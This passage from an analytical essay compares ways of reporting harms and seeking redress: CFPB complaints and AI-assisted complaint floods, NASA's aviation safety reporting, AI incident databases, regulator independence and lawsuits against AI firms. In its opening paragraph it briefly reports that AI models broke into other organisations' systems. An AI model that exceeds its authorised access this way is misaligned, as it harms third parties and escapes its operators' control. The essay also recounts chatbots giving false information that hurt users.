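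The FTC had reasons other than the complaints to act each time. Two weeks before the 2025 orders, parents in California had sued OpenAI over their teenage son's suicide, and the case was national news. By October 2026 the companies themselves had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. FTC staff may well have searched Consumer Sentinel too, but showing that the complaints influenced either decision would take an internal memo or a court filing that cites them.

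### Fifteen days for the lender

Suppose a borrower applies online for a personal loan and software rejects her application within seconds. US law entitles her to the main reasons for the rejection, and the lender's notice lists an unpaid debt on her credit report. The debt belongs to somebody else. She can complain to the CFPB about both the lender and the credit bureau that reported the debt. A single submission about a credit report can name up to four companies.

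The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025 and sent almost 6 million of them to companies, 97% of those within a day, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). It referred 3% to other regulators and found 7% not actionable. Some complaints about debt collectors go to the FTC, where the complainant can expect no answer. A company that receives a complaint from the CFPB has 15 calendar days to respond. If it needs longer, it must send an interim explanation and then a final response within 60 days. Companies met these deadlines for 99.6% of complaints.

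The lender, not the CFPB, decides whether the borrower is right, much as a Chinese bureau answers the petitions against it. But the lender must choose a category that describes the outcome. "Closed with explanation" means that the borrower got a written answer and no relief. The shares below are based on complaints that the CFPB sent to companies in 2025, excluding those that companies returned or were still reviewing.

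| Complaint about | Complaints received | Money | Other relief | Explanation only | No timely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit reports | 5,806,844 | under 1% | 40% | 51% | under 1% |
| Credit cards | 114,101 | 12% | 19% | 63% | under 1% |
| Checking or savings accounts | 104,227 | 10% | 5% | 83% | under 1% |
| Student loans | 23,687 | under 1% | 1% | 66% | 31% |
| Personal loans | 13,532 | 3% | 4% | 86% | 4% |
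| All products | 6,635,408 | under 1% | 37% | 53% | under 1% |

The borrower has a much better chance of redress from the credit bureau than from the lender. If the bureau deletes the debt, she gets redress, because her file is now correct. But the lender's refusal still stands, and she will probably have to apply again.

Companies reported paying complainants $104.8 million in 2025. More than half, $59.7 million, went to people who complained about checking or savings accounts, though they filed under 2% of complaints. Those who got money received roughly $7,000 each on average. Companies reported paying $2.1 million in total for the 5.8 million complaints about credit reports.

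### How far to trust the relief rate

The CFPB does not verify the payments that companies report. It does review their responses, and it found that companies that chose the wrong category had usually marked a complaint as explained when the consumer had received relief. These errors would make the reported relief rate too low. But in June 2026 the CFPB said that companies had been using different definitions of non-monetary relief, so the 40% figure for credit reports may combine different outcomes.

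The average for the year may also hide a steep fall. The Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, found in the CFPB's public data that about half of complaints used to bring some relief, but fewer than 5% did by November 2025. This is compatible with the CFPB's 37%. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* put the number of complaints in the first half of 2025 at 2.5 million. If half of those that the CFPB forwarded brought relief, the rate for the rest of the year would have to be about 30%, an average that could include a collapse in the autumn. Part of the fall may reflect delay, because companies can take 60 days to give a final answer, so the relief rate for the newest complaints always looks lower.

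A year later, the local news report *Complaints rise, relief falls as CFPB cuts hit tri-state consumers* (News 12, 2026) also found that complaints were up and fewer consumers were getting relief.

### Do forwarding and publication change what companies do?

Forwarding complaints to companies probably helps. Of the people who complained to the CFPB about credit cards in 2025, 93% said they had already tried to settle the matter with the company, yet 31% of the complaints ended in money or other relief after the CFPB forwarded them. Unlike the Chinese factory experiment, this comparison has no control group, so some of these customers might have succeeded on a second attempt without the CFPB. Companies also dispute how often customers had contacted them first.

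The evidence on publication is better. Dou and Roh, in *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection*, found that after the CFPB began publishing mortgage complaints in 2013, banks with more complaints in a local market lost more mortgage applications there. Banks therefore have a commercial reason to avoid complaints, whatever the regulator does. The credit bureaus, which attract most of the complaints, face little of this pressure because their paying customers are lenders and borrowers can't move their files to a competitor.

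### Where the fivefold figure comes from

An October 2026 article on the site Auton AI News, *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026), says that complaints had risen fivefold by September because ordinary people, not fraudsters, were using AI to file them. It credits this to research by Chris Schmitz, who studies AI and government.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) appears to be a study of "agentic flooding", its term for surges in demand that strain a public service because AI has made the service easier to use. The search for such surges covered 12 countries. An AI model suggested 2,288 services to examine, and a human reviewer confirmed 84 cases. A case was included only if an official or another reputable source had blamed AI for the surge. In 87% of the cases, people used AI to write legally sophisticated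 text with little effort and generally handled the rest of the process themselves.

The study does not show that AI caused a fivefold rise at the CFPB. Schmitz and colleagues write that their data support "no causal or quantitative claims" about the role of AI agents. They collected only cases that somebody had already attributed to AI. Their yearly figures stop at 2025, so any figure for September 2026 must come from another source.

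As a count, fivefold is believable. The CFPB received 1.66 million complaints in 2023, 3.19 million in 2024 and 6.64 million in 2025, which is already a fourfold increase. The newest figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* came out on 1 December 2026, and Bracken (2026), in *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database*, reports that it counted almost 5.4 million complaints sent to companies from January to September. That is about as many as it counted for the whole of 2025. (GAO's total for 2025 is lower than the CFPB's, probably because it leaves out some 540,000 complaints that companies returned without a substantive answer.)

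It is unclear how much of the growth in complaints AI tools caused. Complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The CFPB attributes the later growth partly to AI tools, but also to influencers who tell their followers to complain and to credit repair firms, which charge people to get bad entries removed from their credit reports. American Banker also cites a scam that spread on TikTok in 2025.

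### Thousands of copies of the same letter

The complaint texts suggest that many were produced by an older method, copying form letters. McKenna (2026), in *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun by Credit Washers*, compared 3.8 million published complaint texts. Three in five of those from 2025 matched another word for word. A quarter of all the texts the CFPB had published came from 204 letters, each copied about 4,700 times on average. McKenna writes for the fraud-prevention industry and prepared the analysis with an AI model. Some matches are innocent, since a borrower who complains about three credit bureaus may use the same text for each, but that cannot account for thousands of copies of one letter.

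A chatbot normally words each letter a little differently, so identical letters look more like templates that somebody sold or shared, though software may still have submitted them. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) estimated from writing style that AI had helped to write about 18% of the text in financial complaints by late 2024. Even if none of those complaints would have existed without AI, they were too few to explain why the total almost doubled that year. The AI-assisted share has probably grown since.

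Nobody knows how many of the copied complaints are false. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says that 95% to 98% of the complaints sent to credit bureaus come from credit repair organisations. In 2025, however, companies returned only about 470,000 complaints for suspected fraud and 63,000 because an unauthorised third party was involved, together about 9% of what the CFPB sent them. Credit repair firms try to hide their involvement, so the true share is probably higher. But someone who pays such a firm, or copies a letter from the internet, may still have a real error on their credit report.

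### What the flood does to an honest complaint

In *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, Shin, Kim and Shin analysed more than a million CFPB complaints and found that those written with AI were more likely to bring relief. Their experiments suggest that this was partly because the writing was clearer and more persuasive. AI can therefore improve access to redress for borrowers who could not have written a convincing letter alone.

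Helping her gets harder when millions of other letters arrive too. The CFPB copes fairly well, because software forwards most complaints the same day. The extra work falls on the companies, which have to separate her dispute from the copies, and they do this in very different ways. One credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of complaints returned for suspected fraud, so the same letter could count as a dispute at one bureau and as fraud at another. The companies now have the shortage of investigators that the public office had in the earlier example of 10,000 complaints.

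Relief also becomes a less reliable sign that a complaint was justified. The three big credit bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Some of these complaints led to corrected errors. Others may have removed accurate records of missed payments, because deleting an entry can be cheaper than checking it. Lenders who later rely on those credit reports bear the cost.

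The flood has affected some of the data much more than the rest. Credit reports account for 88% of complaints, so a rise in the CFPB's total is weak evidence of problems with banks or mortgages, but readers can still examine the other products separately. The CFPB says that until it fixes these problems it cannot rely on the data to reflect actual market conditions. GAO found the data reliable enough to describe trends in the number and types of complaints. These judgments are compatible because GAO looked for missing data, obvious errors and inconsistencies, and a fictitious complaint with every field filled in would pass all three tests. GAO also asked how the CFPB maintains and analyses the data, and the CFPB referred GAO to public information.

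### Fewer staff and more hurdles

The CFPB has been shrinking while complaints increase. Citing the GAO audit, Bracken reports that the CFPB lost nearly 40% of its workforce between January 2025 and July 2026 and has proposed cutting the remaining staff by another 67%. The plan would leave the team that handles complaints 40% smaller than at the start of 2025, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026). The Federal Reserve OIG's *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026) found that cancelled or interrupted contracts also temporarily disrupted complaint work.

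Cuts elsewhere in the CFPB may matter more to the borrower. The bureau closed 83% of its ongoing examinations of companies and ended or withdrew from 57% of its enforcement cases, so a lender that dismisses a forwarded complaint now has less reason to fear that an examiner will ask why.

Schmitz and colleagues predict that governments facing a flood of submissions will first make submitting harder, through measures such as fees, caps and identity checks, because these are quick to introduce. They warn that such barriers deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most. The CFPB has added barriers of this kind. Since 4 February 2026, its notices have told people not to complain about a credit report until they have disputed the entry with the credit bureau, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFPB Takes Steps to Reduce the Number of People Who Seek Help* (2026). People must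 also attest that their complaint is true. American Banker's *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* reports that the credit bureaus and industry groups influenced these changes.

In June the CFPB announced a second set of changes, as PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026) reported. People who create an online account must now confirm an email address and a mobile number. A new manual tells companies how to use the outcome categories, which should make the relief rate more meaningful. The CFPB also redefined its backlog to include only complaints that have waited more than 30 days, which reduces the reported backlog without resolving any complaints.

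It is also considering letting credit bureaus return a complaint if the consumer has not first disputed the entry with them. That would be risky, because bureaus and consumers often disagree about whether the consumer has done so. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) has a section on these disagreements. If a bureau's records omit a consumer's dispute, the bureau could return her complaint about it.

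National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* quotes both sides. Joann Needleman, a lawyer who works with the industry, says real disputes are getting lost among false ones. Dean Kaplan runs a debt collection agency and might be expected to welcome fewer complaints, but he thinks the identity checks will deter honest people and hardly reduce frivolous complaints. GAO's count supports his second point so far, since there were as many complaints in nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025. The count doesn't measure how many honest people gave up.

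On 14 August 2026 the CFPB said it would stop publishing the text of consumers' complaints (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). The CFPB argues that the texts are one-sided, often mislead readers and bring little benefit. Tal (2026), in *CFPB's removal of customer complaint data is a major mistake*, replies that the financial industry is losing a vital source of information. Tal has a stake in this because she founded a company that analyses complaints, but the loss affects more than her business.

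Researchers could search the published texts for the word "algorithm" to find out how many borrowers blamed one for a refusal. Outsiders could also use the texts to find the 204 letters and estimate how much of the writing came from AI. For complaints filed from now on, only the CFPB and the companies will be able to check whether a surge comes from credit repair firms, chatbots or people with errors on their credit reports.

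## Incident databases that promise no remedy

The best case for collecting reports without offering redress comes from American aviation. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other pilots. *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, reports that United also told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which did not know what to do with the information.

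A complaint office would probably not have prevented the crash, because United's passengers had landed safely and had nothing to complain about. Near misses are very common. In a hospital study that Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim cite in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 82% of the reported safety incidents harmed nobody. The people who know most about a near miss are often those who caused it, and they will hesitate to report it if they could lose their licence for doing so.

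### How NASA handles a pilot's mistake

The FAA opened its own reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. The pilots' union told the FAA that someone else had to receive the reports. In April 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) instead, with money from the FAA.

Suppose a pilot misreads a chart and climbs above her assigned altitude. Nobody is hurt, and she reports the mistake to NASA on a form. Two analysts read it within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and one of them may phone her for details. Staff then remove everything that could identify her, return the strip of the form with her name and the date as a receipt, and destroy the original. If the chart is confusing, NASA alerts whoever can correct it, but it cannot order a correction. In 2023, after one such alert,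 Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that was hard to see in bad weather.

The pilot also gets some protection. The FAA will not use her report against her. If it learns of her mistake from another source, it can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets the conditions in its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). She must have broken the rule by accident, have had no FAA violation in the previous five years, and have reported within 10 days, with the returned strip as proof of the date. The case must not involve a crime, an accident or a sign that she is unfit to fly.

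NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. It also publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons and a searchable database of selected reports. NASA credits the reports with contributing to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical phases of flight, but says nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

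### Why pilots report, and what a passenger gets

Having reports go to NASA instead of the FAA seems to have mattered a great deal. The FAA's programme received no reports in six months, while NASA's averaged about 400 a month in its early days. Strong immunity, which the FAA's deputy administrator had also pushed for, may explain some of the difference. It cannot explain all of it, because about 42% of reports involve no broken rule, according to AOPA.

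A neutral recipient isn't enough to ensure participation either. NASA runs a reporting system for the railways similar to the one for aviation, but Wei and Heim point out that only 23 of some 800 US railroad companies took part. Some companies withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. In aviation, by contrast, the FAA had involved the industry early in the design.

A passenger who breaks an arm in turbulence gets nothing from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA asks people not to report accidents there, and it passes any accident reports it receives, with names, to accident investigators and the FAA. If she is only bruised and a flight attendant reports the incident, NASA removes the names and destroys the original report, which leaves her with very little she could use in a claim.

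A passenger loses little when ASRS offers no remedy, because ASRS does not replace any other channel. Airlines must still file the reports that other rules require, the FAA can act on what it learns from other sources, and the passenger can sue. An AI reporting system modelled on ASRS would be much harder on the people harmed if they had no other channel.

### Getting into the AI Incident Database

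Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, with aviation as one of his models. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide what to include using the tests in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). They ask whether a specific event took place, whether it caused harm or nearly did, and whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without AI. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as a near miss, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't.

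Editors of the AI Incident Database summarise in about 500 characters what public sources allege, using words such as "reportedly" where needed. They do not rule on whether the allegations are true. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 750 incidents and concludes that some uncertainty about causes, severity and the extent of harm is unavoidable.

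The need for a public source excludes many people. The refused welfare applicant in the Dutch example could open the submission form, but it requires a web address and the text of a source. If no journalist, court or campaign group has written about her case, she has only a letter from the city, though editors might accept an account she had published herself.

In September 2026, the newest cases on the home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, included that of Rebecca Green, an Australian patient. An AI program that transcribed her medical appointment had reportedly added a false claim of illegal drug use to her record. The editors took the case from a story by ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. The entry may warn other clinics, but it cannot correct her record.

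By then the entry numbers had reached 1,697. The true total is probably a little lower, because editors merge duplicates and retire the spare numbers. According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the editors added 148 entries between May and July, of which 27 concern scams and impersonation and 25 concern political influence. Only eight belong to the group covering public-sector power, civil rights and automated decisions by institutions, which includes access to social benefits.

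These numbers do not show how common each harm is. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a small country. Atherton had found reports of fake election videos there and then searched the local press for earlier cases. In the previous three months, Atherton had searched news sources across the Balkans for missed incidents. This work makes the database less dependent on English-language news, but the totals also partly reflect where an editor chose to look. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, which charts the yearly totals, warns that the true number of incidents is probably higher.

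According to McGregor's *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), a Guardian report on deepfake fraud relied on the database's analysis, and international standards work has built on it. Wei and Heim found that most of the leading contributors to the database came from civil society, with companies and governments contributing less.

### Nineteen thousand entries from the news

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which listed about 19,565 entries in early December 2026. The public cannot yet add to it, but the OECD is developing a submission process.

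The entries come from a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small OpenAI model removes events that seem unrelated, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common answer becomes the final label. Another model writes the summary from three of the articles. The OECD does not verify the articles' claims.

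A warning alone can count as a hazard. Nine of the 17 entries at the top of the list in early December were hazards, and seven of those were warnings or advice from public figures and institutions, including one from Elon Musk about human extinction. But a family that wrongly loses a benefit does not appear on the list unless the press covers it.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the coverage into 14 themes and tracks how attention shifts between them. Tracking attention is a sensible use of the data, because a rising count may only reflect journalists' growing interest.

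The OECD's software adds articles to an event for up to four days. The OECD warns that articles published later are likely to look like a separate event, so the original entry will rarely show whether the victim received any remedy. The AI Incident Database is better for this because its editors can add later articles to an entry and record responses such as compensation.

Both collections omit harms that nobody recognises as AI failures, near misses that never become known outside the company, and routine refusals that no journalist would report. The OECD says its collection covers only a subset of incidents, and it plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. These should bring in more ordinary cases, but only from people who have already sued or complained.

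### Seven design choices and a missing one

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven design choices. The table applies these to ASRS and to a hypothetical public portal that would suit the applicant who was refused welfare.

| Choice | ASRS | Portal for people harmed by AI |
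|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Mostly aviation staff, to a body that does not regulate them | The public, to a regulator |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety and rights |
| How far the risk has gone | Hazards and near misses | Mostly actual harm |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Who knows the reporter's name | NASA, until it has processed the report | The regulator, and the company if the complainant agrees |
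| What follows a report | Alerts and published lessons | Audits and regulatory action |

Wei and Heim think learning and accountability usually need separate systems, because a choice that helps one often harms the other. For example, NASA gains trust by destroying the original form so that it keeps no names, but a regulator cannot get a benefit restored for somebody it cannot identify.

Most of the systems examined do not accept reports of both safety and rights incidents. If engineers designed an AI portal to record accidents, a welfare applicant might find no category for a wrongly refused benefit.

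A portal also has to reach people. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers with a product problem had reported it to the retailer or service provider, and only 10% had told a government agency. A government portal would therefore miss most complaints unless companies passed them on. It could at least spare people the search for the right agency. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of incidents ranging from pollution to railroad accidents and forwards them to the agencies responsible. For pesticides, farm workers, doctors and poison control centres supply information for reports that pass from local to state to national systems.

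None of the seven choices is about redress, so a government could make all of them without deciding whether a complainant gets an answer. Wei and Heim define accountability as holding those responsible to account through corrective action or penalties, neither of which has to benefit the complainant. They also found that 14 of the 30 articles they reviewed on AI incident reporting did not discuss what should happen after a report.

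### A US hub, and reports of flaws

In June 2026 members of Congress introduced H.R. 9333, a bill that would define kinds of AI incident and set out a path to federal reporting. McGregor welcomes its voluntary starting points and advises governments to begin with security incidents. Governments already have long experience coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, and powerful companies resist such reporting less than they resist records of harm that could increase their liability.

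That may be the easiest way to start a hub, but the welfare applicant, the shopkeeper whom a chatbot called a fraudster and the injured warehouse worker would all have to wait, because nobody attacked an AI system in their cases. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a system that would include them sooner. It combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with an accessible channel for the public.

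Outsiders can also find flaws before anyone is hurt. A researcher who discovers that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicine doses wants the company to fix it and does not need redress. Wei and Heim suggest that such reports may need their own channel, because some flaws can be found only by experts, and ordinary product complaints could overwhelm a shared channel. They also point to work by Longpre and colleagues on standard formats for these reports.

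Software security is an imperfect model for AI incident reporting. A company can often close a security hole with a patch, but a language model may give a harmful answer only some of the time. If a chatbot recommends a bad dose once in a hundred answers, retraining may only make the error rarer, and a researcher would have to repeat the test many times to know whether the fix worked.

### What companies do not write down

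McGregor hoped that companies and governments would build their own incident collections and share them. He writes that after eight years this has not happened as he had hoped, and for companies he mainly blames the fear of lawsuits. Someone who sues for damages has to establish a harm. A company's honest internal account of how its chatbot hurt somebody would help prove it, and a court may order the company to hand that account over. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 other suits awaited the outcome. McGregor says many companies instead keep user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

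Some evidence for this comes from other fields. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. They also cite research suggesting that firms worried about litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. Neither finding shows how much AI companies leave unrecorded.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make the next product safer, but it could also deprive the warehouse worker of the evidence she needs to show why the machine broke her arm.

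He also wants AI to adopt aviation's "blameless" culture, which treats the first failure as a chance to learn rather than a reason to punish. Aviation is less forgiving than that, because ASRS does not protect reports of accidents or crimes, and the FAA can still punish a deliberate violation it learns about from another source. The waiver also covers only the FAA's penalties, not what an airline owes an injured passenger.

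The threat of consequences can also make companies more careful. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, who found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average.

The opposite worry is that victims have little reason to file a report that does nothing for them. Pilots have good reasons to report, because they may escape a penalty and will fly the same routes again. In February 2026 pilots filed 69% of the 8,846 reports to ASRS. Passengers could appear only in the "military/other" group, which filed less than 8%. Americans send the Federal Trade Commission millions of reports without any promise of individual help, so some people may report without hoping for redress. But the mother in Utah who reported ChatGPT was asking for help, and the number of reports does not show how many people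 expected help.

McGregor's argument is strongest for near misses, where protecting an engineer who speaks up takes nothing away from a victim. It is much weaker once somebody has been hurt, because the same protection can deprive the victim of proof she needs. Aviation rules make this distinction by promising confidentiality to a pilot who nearly caused an accident but requiring the airline to report an actual accident.

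## How independence changes the comparison

Pilots began reporting their mistakes once the reports went to NASA, which could not suspend their licences. People who want redress need independence for a different reason. Somebody has to rule against a department or a company, which is hard for an official whose boss also runs the department.

Institutional independence has four parts, and a body can have one without the others:

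- Independence from the party complained about. Does the accused, or somebody the accused answers to, control the people who handle the complaint?
- Independence from the political executive. Can a president, governor or Party secretary dismiss those people?
- Independence of appeals. Can an unhappy complainant go to somebody outside the receiver's chain of command?
- Independence in publishing. Can the findings come out even if the receiver's superiors would prefer silence?

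| Receiver | From the accused | From the executive | Appeals | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County xinfang office | Weak: the same local leaders command both | None | Only to higher levels of the same hierarchy | Leaders decide |
| EU AI Office | Strong | Weak: it is part of the Commission | None under the AI Act | It must publish some decisions |
| California's emergency office | Strong | None: it is under the governor | None | The law requires a yearly summary but keeps reports secret |
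| FTC | Strong | Weak since June 2026 | None, because it does not decide individual complaints | Public records requests can bring complaints to light |
| Company complaint desk | None | Usually strong | Inside the company, then courts or arbitration | The company decides, unless a court or regulator intervenes |

The AI Office is in a slightly awkward position because it polices AI companies for a Commission that also wants Europe to build and use more AI. It has had one unit for compliance and another for innovation. This does not prove that it is lenient, and it did press OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Complaints against EU institutions go to a separate body, the European Data Protection Supervisor.

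The European Commission says national authorities should be "independent, impartial and unbiased", but the contact point it listed for Ireland was the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment. Although a contact point does not necessarily decide cases, an Irish complainant might reasonably wonder whether an enterprise minister would be willing to upset a large technology employer.

In California, the governor appoints the head of the emergency office. The attorney general, whom voters elect separately, did not need the governor's permission to sue OpenAI.

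### The FTC loses its protection

For most of its history, the FTC was the standard American example of an agency independent of the president. A 1914 law let presidents dismiss its commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without alleging any of these. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the only reason she received was that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities.

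The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) sets out the reasoning. The majority held that the FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in court. It also held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be free to remove any FTC commissioner. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected the commissioners.

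The Court preserved Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal in a separate ruling the same day. The three dissenters asked why only the agency that sets monetary policy should keep this protection. The Congressional Research Service thinks the president can probably now remove members of dozens of other commissions at will.

The ruling changes almost nothing for the mother in Utah who reported ChatGPT, because the FTC did not resolve individual complaints even when its commissioners were secure in their jobs. The danger comes later, when thousands of complaints have revealed a pattern and the commissioners vote on whether to sue. A commissioner can now lose her job for voting to sue a company the president likes or to spare one he dislikes.

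Congress could still impose procedures on the agency, such as requiring a minimum number of commissioners for a decision, or votes from both parties. It could presumably also require the agency to answer complainants, since the Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies.

### Is a company's complaint desk the closest parallel?

Unlike a company's complaint desk, which is part of the company, a xinfang office is at least formally separate from the bureau it forwards a petition to.

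Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada shows how a company can learn from a complaint without compensating the person who made it. In 2022, after a grandmother's death, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly answered that customers could claim the discount after travelling. When Moffatt claimed it, the airline conceded that the chatbot's words had been misleading and said it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but it refused to refund the difference.

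Moffatt then went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims. In February 2024 the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 in damages, interest and fees. A Chinese petitioner has no such tribunal to turn to when a bureau rejects her claim.

A company can also refund a customer without asking anyone's permission, while a xinfang office has no power to pay. Many customers can switch to another company, though a borrower with an error on her credit report cannot. Local officials in China have sent staff to railway stations to detain people who petition against them, which an airline cannot do to customers who complain.

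But companies can make outside help harder to reach. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use sent most disputes with US customers to private arbitration and barred class actions. If the shopkeeper whom a chatbot called a fraudster had never used it, those terms would not bind her, so she might be freer to sue than a paying customer.

The Dutch welfare office is probably a closer parallel than any company. Like the Chinese bureau that measured the villager's woodland, it would judge a complaint about its own decision and have to pay if the applicant won. The two women's positions differ mainly because there are courts and an ombudsman outside the Dutch office.

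### What a more distant court is worth in China

A reform of the Chinese courts that hear cases against the government offers unusually good evidence on the value of independence. Before the reform, a farmer who thought a county had paid too little for her land had to sue in that county's court, whose president ranked well below the county's Party secretary. After changes to the law in 2014, many areas moved such cases to the court of another county in the same prefecture.

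Cao, Liu and Zhou (2023), in *Suing the government under weak rule of law*, examined 62,392 judgments from 2,000 counties between 2013 and 2018. Counties adopted the reform at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in counties that had moved their cases with changes in those that had not. Governments lost 41% of all the cases, and the reform raised their chance of losing by 3.9 percentage points, or roughly a tenth.

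Some prefectures sent every case to one central court. The county that hosted this court got the rest of the reform package, but its own court still heard the cases against it. Cao and colleagues found no significant effect in these host counties, which suggests that the effect elsewhere came from the court's distance from the accused. The estimate is imprecise, though, and the difference between host counties and the others is only just statistically significant. Giving judges secure posts and moving control of court budgets to the province had no detectable effect on who won.

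Individuals gained more than firms, and the reform helped particularly against powerful departments such as the police. It helped less against a county government as a whole, perhaps because county leaders could still put pressure on the neighbouring court. Ma, Cheng and He found a similar pattern in more than 238,000 judgments. They studied railway courts, which answer to provincial high courts instead of local ones. These courts sided with citizens more often only at the lowest level, and the advantage disappeared in cases against higher-ranking agencies.

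Plaintiffs across the country have been winning more often. In *The Rise of the Chinese Judiciary and Its Limits*, Zhang and Liu (2025) put their success rate at 33.2% in 2014 and 42.2% in 2020. But they count a case as won if the court upheld any part of the claim, and a court can rule that the county broke the law without awarding any money. A closer comparison for the villager who wants the difference for her woodland is people who asked for a specific sum after the state took their land or homes. Judges supported 2.8% of those claims in 2014 and 7.7% in 2020.

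The courts do not review the Party's own decisions, and Zhang and Liu write that local governments increasingly issue decisions jointly with the Party to avoid being sued. Petitioners whom the police detained for "abnormal petitioning" in Beijing won only 31 of 694 court cases.

The Supreme People's Court's 2018 interpretation bars people from challenging the answer to a petition in these courts, and a request for administrative reconsideration can also be refused. In 2024 a petitioner surnamed Cheng sought reconsideration of a housing bureau's reply, and the city government of Sanmenxia, in Henan, refused to take the case.

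Complaints to a regulator are different because the same interpretation lets a person sue over how an agency handled her complaint, or failed to handle it, according to a note by the Chinese law firm Guantao. The agency must have a duty to deal with such complaints, and she must have complained to protect her own rights. The shopkeeper might therefore be able to sue a Chinese regulator for ignoring her complaint about a chatbot. The EU's AI Act gives her no such right, though she would probably prefer to have a European judge hear her case.

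Very few people sued before the reforms, but the number of cases that courts accepted rose by 79% between 2014 and 2020. Zhang and Liu attribute the largest jump, in 2015, mainly to a rule that stopped courts from turning cases away. Many people had apparently been willing to sue all along. This casts doubt on Zhang Taisu's explanation for the earlier lack of lawsuits. He thought people disliked confronting officials under a procedure that required a public trial and banned mediation, in which case greater independence would have attracted few new plaintiffs.

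### Redress through lawsuits against AI companies

Outside China, people have already used lawsuits to win money from AI companies, a remedy that none of the complaint channels offers. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per book, to settle a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The novelist who cannot complain through the EU's tool could claim a share if her book was on the settlement's list.

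Lawsuits can also address harms that regulators were slow to take up. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle her case and several others. Parents in California also sued OpenAI over their son's death.

A judge has to rule on a valid claim, but lawyers look for cases with many victims or very serious injuries. The refused welfare applicant's case has neither. A year of waiting could hurt her, but the lost benefit is worth too little to interest a lawyer.

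Settlements can also reverse the usual problem with xinfang by providing redress but little information. Character.AI and Google did not disclose the terms of their settlements with the families, so the public learned less than it would have from a trial.

### Who holds the facts

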